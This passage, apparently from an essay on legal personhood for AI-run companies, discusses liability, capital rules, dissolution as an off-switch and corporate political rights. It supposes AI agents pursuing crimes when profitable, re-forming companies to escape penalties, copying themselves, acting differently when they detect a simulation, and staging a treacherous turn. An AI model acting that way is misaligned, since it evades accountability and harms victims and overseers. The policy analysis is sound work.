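| A salaried manager with a $50,000 bonus at stake | A 20% chance of prison | Not worth it if avoiding prison is worth over $250,000 to the manager |

A salaried manager who goes along with a criminal scheme risks prison for a small share of the profit, which is a strong argument for requiring a human in charge. But the requirement only helps if that person knows about the scheme and can stop it. A paid frontman who never looks at the business cannot weigh the risk, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that he committed a crime.

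An AI agent can't go to prison, but it might lose the company's future business. Suppose the authorities close the company whenever they catch the scheme, and the agent can't start again elsewhere. If the agent weighs only money, the scheme stops being worthwhile once that future business is worth more than $9.7 million, the same figure as for the manager who keeps the proceeds. If the agent can instead form a replacement company for $110 and keep its customers, it loses little more than the $300,000.

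The A-corp and the M-corp differ most on whether agents can abandon one company for another. The A-corp proposal relies on their being unable to, and the M-corp scenario assumes that they can. The outcome depends on the technology and on whether banks, data centres and registries can recognise the same agent when it returns under a new name.

The example also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the average financial result. Many human managers would refuse to counterfeit a brand even if it were profitable, and developers try to train AI models to refuse too, so fines matter most when that training fails.

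### Could a company protect the people who made the AI?

An older objection to legal personhood for AI is that it would protect the people behind the software. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument in 2017 in *Of, for, and by the People*, written after the European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons. Chesterman relies on their article for his example of the driverless car that owns nothing. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, similarly warn that robot rights could shield firms from legal accountability.

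Chesterman also worries that engineers might make a system autonomous and then disclaim control over what it does, much as shareholders avoid a company's debts. He would rather strengthen existing law by making software traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring businesses to set money aside for the harm they might cause.

Chesterman accepts that legislators could create companies for AI systems if necessary, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already apply to other companies. An A-corp with an identifiable owner and enough capital might meet these conditions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in a paper published through Google DeepMind, also see some use in a limited kind of personhood. They describe it as a bundle of obligations that can make somebody or something accountable, but warn that AI designers can exploit people's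 habit of responding to software as they would to a person.

AI developers already try several ways of avoiding liability. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Her fourteen-year-old son had taken his own life after months of chatting with its software. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, accepted neither argument at that stage. The company did not argue that the chatbot was a legal person, but it could have added that argument if the chatbot had been one.

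Since 1 January 2026, California's law AB 316 has applied to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to Markovic, these defendants cannot avoid a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would presumably fail under this law too.

AB 316 helps claimants, but it doesn't guarantee that they win or get paid. A cyclist suing the T-shirt company in California would still have to prove her case, and a company with $300,000 couldn't pay her $5 million. The law may help more if she can also sue the AI's developer, who is likely to have more money. She would still have to show that the developer was at fault or otherwise liable, because the law removes a defense but doesn't make developers liable for every accident.

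Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has written a paper on how much developers should pay. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he accepts that AI-run companies could have limited liability, but only under demanding conditions.

Zucca worries that owners can divide a business among many companies at almost no cost. Suppose a delivery business has ten vans and $1 million, all in one company. A cyclist injured by one of the vans can collect up to $1 million. If the owner splits the business into ten companies with one van and $100,000 each, the cyclist can collect only up to $100,000. Both arrangements satisfy a rule that sets each company's capital in proportion to its size. Zucca proposes combining the liability of companies under common control, so the cyclist could claim against all ten.

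Zucca is also concerned about many companies using the same AI model. Insurance works best when accidents happen independently, because premiums from the many policyholders without claims can then cover the few who have them. A defect in a shared model could cause thousands of accidents at once and overwhelm the insurers. The developer is best placed to prevent this, but under current law it bears only a small part of the cost. According to Zucca, developers would have to bear nearly all of the losses that the companies using their models could not pay.

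Capital rules might not give developers enough reason to be careful. Some insurance regulations require insurers to hold enough capital to stay solvent in 99.5% of cases. A disaster in the remaining 0.5% barely affects the amount required, so a developer that spends money to prevent it gets almost nothing in return. Zucca would judge capital rules by whether they encourage prevention as well as whether companies can pay their debts.

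His approach would make both of the other proposals safer, because victims of A-corps would have more money to claim and M-corps would gain less by copying themselves. It still depends on finding out which companies are under common control.

### Dissolution as an off-switch

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reach the more reassuring conclusion that every AI-run company already has an off-switch, because a state creates companies and can dissolve them at its discretion. By contrast, a state recognises that human beings have fundamental rights and cannot revoke them.

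Most of their paper is about a harder and still hypothetical case, in which the law recognises an AI system as a natural person with a right to continue existing. They argue that the state could suspend even that system to protect humans, as long as the state preserved it so that it could run again. They don't think current language models qualify for this status.

Alexander and Simon's argument is correct in principle for companies but leaves out two practical difficulties. Dissolving a company doesn't switch off its software. States also cannot usually dissolve companies at will, and Alexander and Simon themselves quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's qualification that dissolution requires "an appropriate process". In the M-corp scenario, a thousand companies could exploit this requirement by each demanding a hearing.

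An off-switch for the software would be more useful, and Delaware's draft at least requires applicants to swear that they have one.

Alexander and Simon also suggest that a dangerous AI system might be easier to control if it had something to gain from cooperating. Salib and Goldstein, two of the scholars who proposed the A-corp, similarly argue that giving AI some rights could make humans safer. An AI system that can own property and make enforceable contracts can profit from trade, and it would risk losing those profits if it attacked its trading partners. This incentive would weaken if the system became strong enough to take what it wanted, as with the treacherous turn.

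### Companies and power

Even a company that never broke the law might give an AI agent a worrying amount of influence. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that companies have acquired many of the rights that people have over several centuries, and argues that an AI running a company would inherit them. In the United States, these include the right to spend money to influence elections, for example by donating to super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited sums.

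The rights would legally belong to the company, but that is little reassurance if the AI agent decides how to use them. Hoel also expects AI systems to use limited rights to argue for more. Unlike a river with legal personality, an AI system could argue persuasively for the vote and, if it succeeded, copy itself to multiply its votes.

*Should AIs be people too*, from Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, raises the same concern, quoting a warning about corporations that lobby politicians and sue people with no human behind them. It distinguishes the narrow personhood of companies from the fuller kind that humans have, which includes voting and free speech. Hoel's example of election spending suggests that American companies already have more than the narrow kind.

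*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world, and argues that this power depends on what people and institutions permit. An AI agent might be better than any human at choosing investments, for example, but it can't invest a pension fund's money until the fund gives it access. On this view, more capable AI does not by itself mean that humans will lose control, and the right response to it is to control what it may do.

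On this argument, company law matters more, because letting an AI agent run a company is one way institutions can give it power. The argument is also somewhat reassuring, because a legislature could let AI-run companies sell T-shirts but forbid them to fund political campaigns, although American courts might object to that ban. Banks, landlords and customers could also refuse to deal with these companies.

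Institutions don't always make such decisions deliberately, however. Delaware and Wyoming never decided that AI agents should control companies, but they accept forms without asking who is in control, and they earn money from doing so. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI systems have only the power humans give them, humans can give them a good deal of it through a series of small commercial decisions.

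### What the two sides disagree about

Experiments could help settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could let AI agents run simulated companies, vary the size of the fines and the chance of detection, and see whether the agents broke the rules less often. They could then let the agents form new companies after a penalty. If fines changed behaviour only when the agents could not form new companies, the A-corp would be of little use without compulsory registration. Such tests would have limits, because an agent that recognised a simulation might behave differently in a real business.

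Whether governments could enforce compulsory registration is also a question of fact, though it is harder to test in advance. Arbel and colleagues expect control over markets and computing power to be enough to enforce it. Hoel and Aguirre expect companies to escape through copying and weak jurisdictions, but their own proposals for a registry and a human controller would face much the same problem.

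Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Arbel and colleagues judge a legal rule by whether it prevents harm and compensates victims. By that test, the fact that nobody could go to prison would matter little if A-corps caused fewer injuries than ordinary companies. Hoel believes that rights should belong to conscious human beings and the organisations they form, so he would object even to an M-corp that always obeyed the law.

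Some philosophers and lawyers reject that restriction. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote that denying personhood to autonomous AI would be at best "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". The case for the A-corp doesn't depend on this claim, because someone who thinks software deserves no rights can still want it to have a company that a court can fine.

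People with different values would also divide the cost of accidents differently. Suppose the T-shirt seller chose well-tested software, supervised it sensibly and gave her company a reasonable amount of money, but its van caused a cyclist $5 million in losses. If limited liability holds, the cyclist bears most of the loss. Making the seller pay could bankrupt someone who did nothing wrong, while making the developer pay would raise the price of AI for every customer. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost among businesses that use AI agents, including those that never have an accident.
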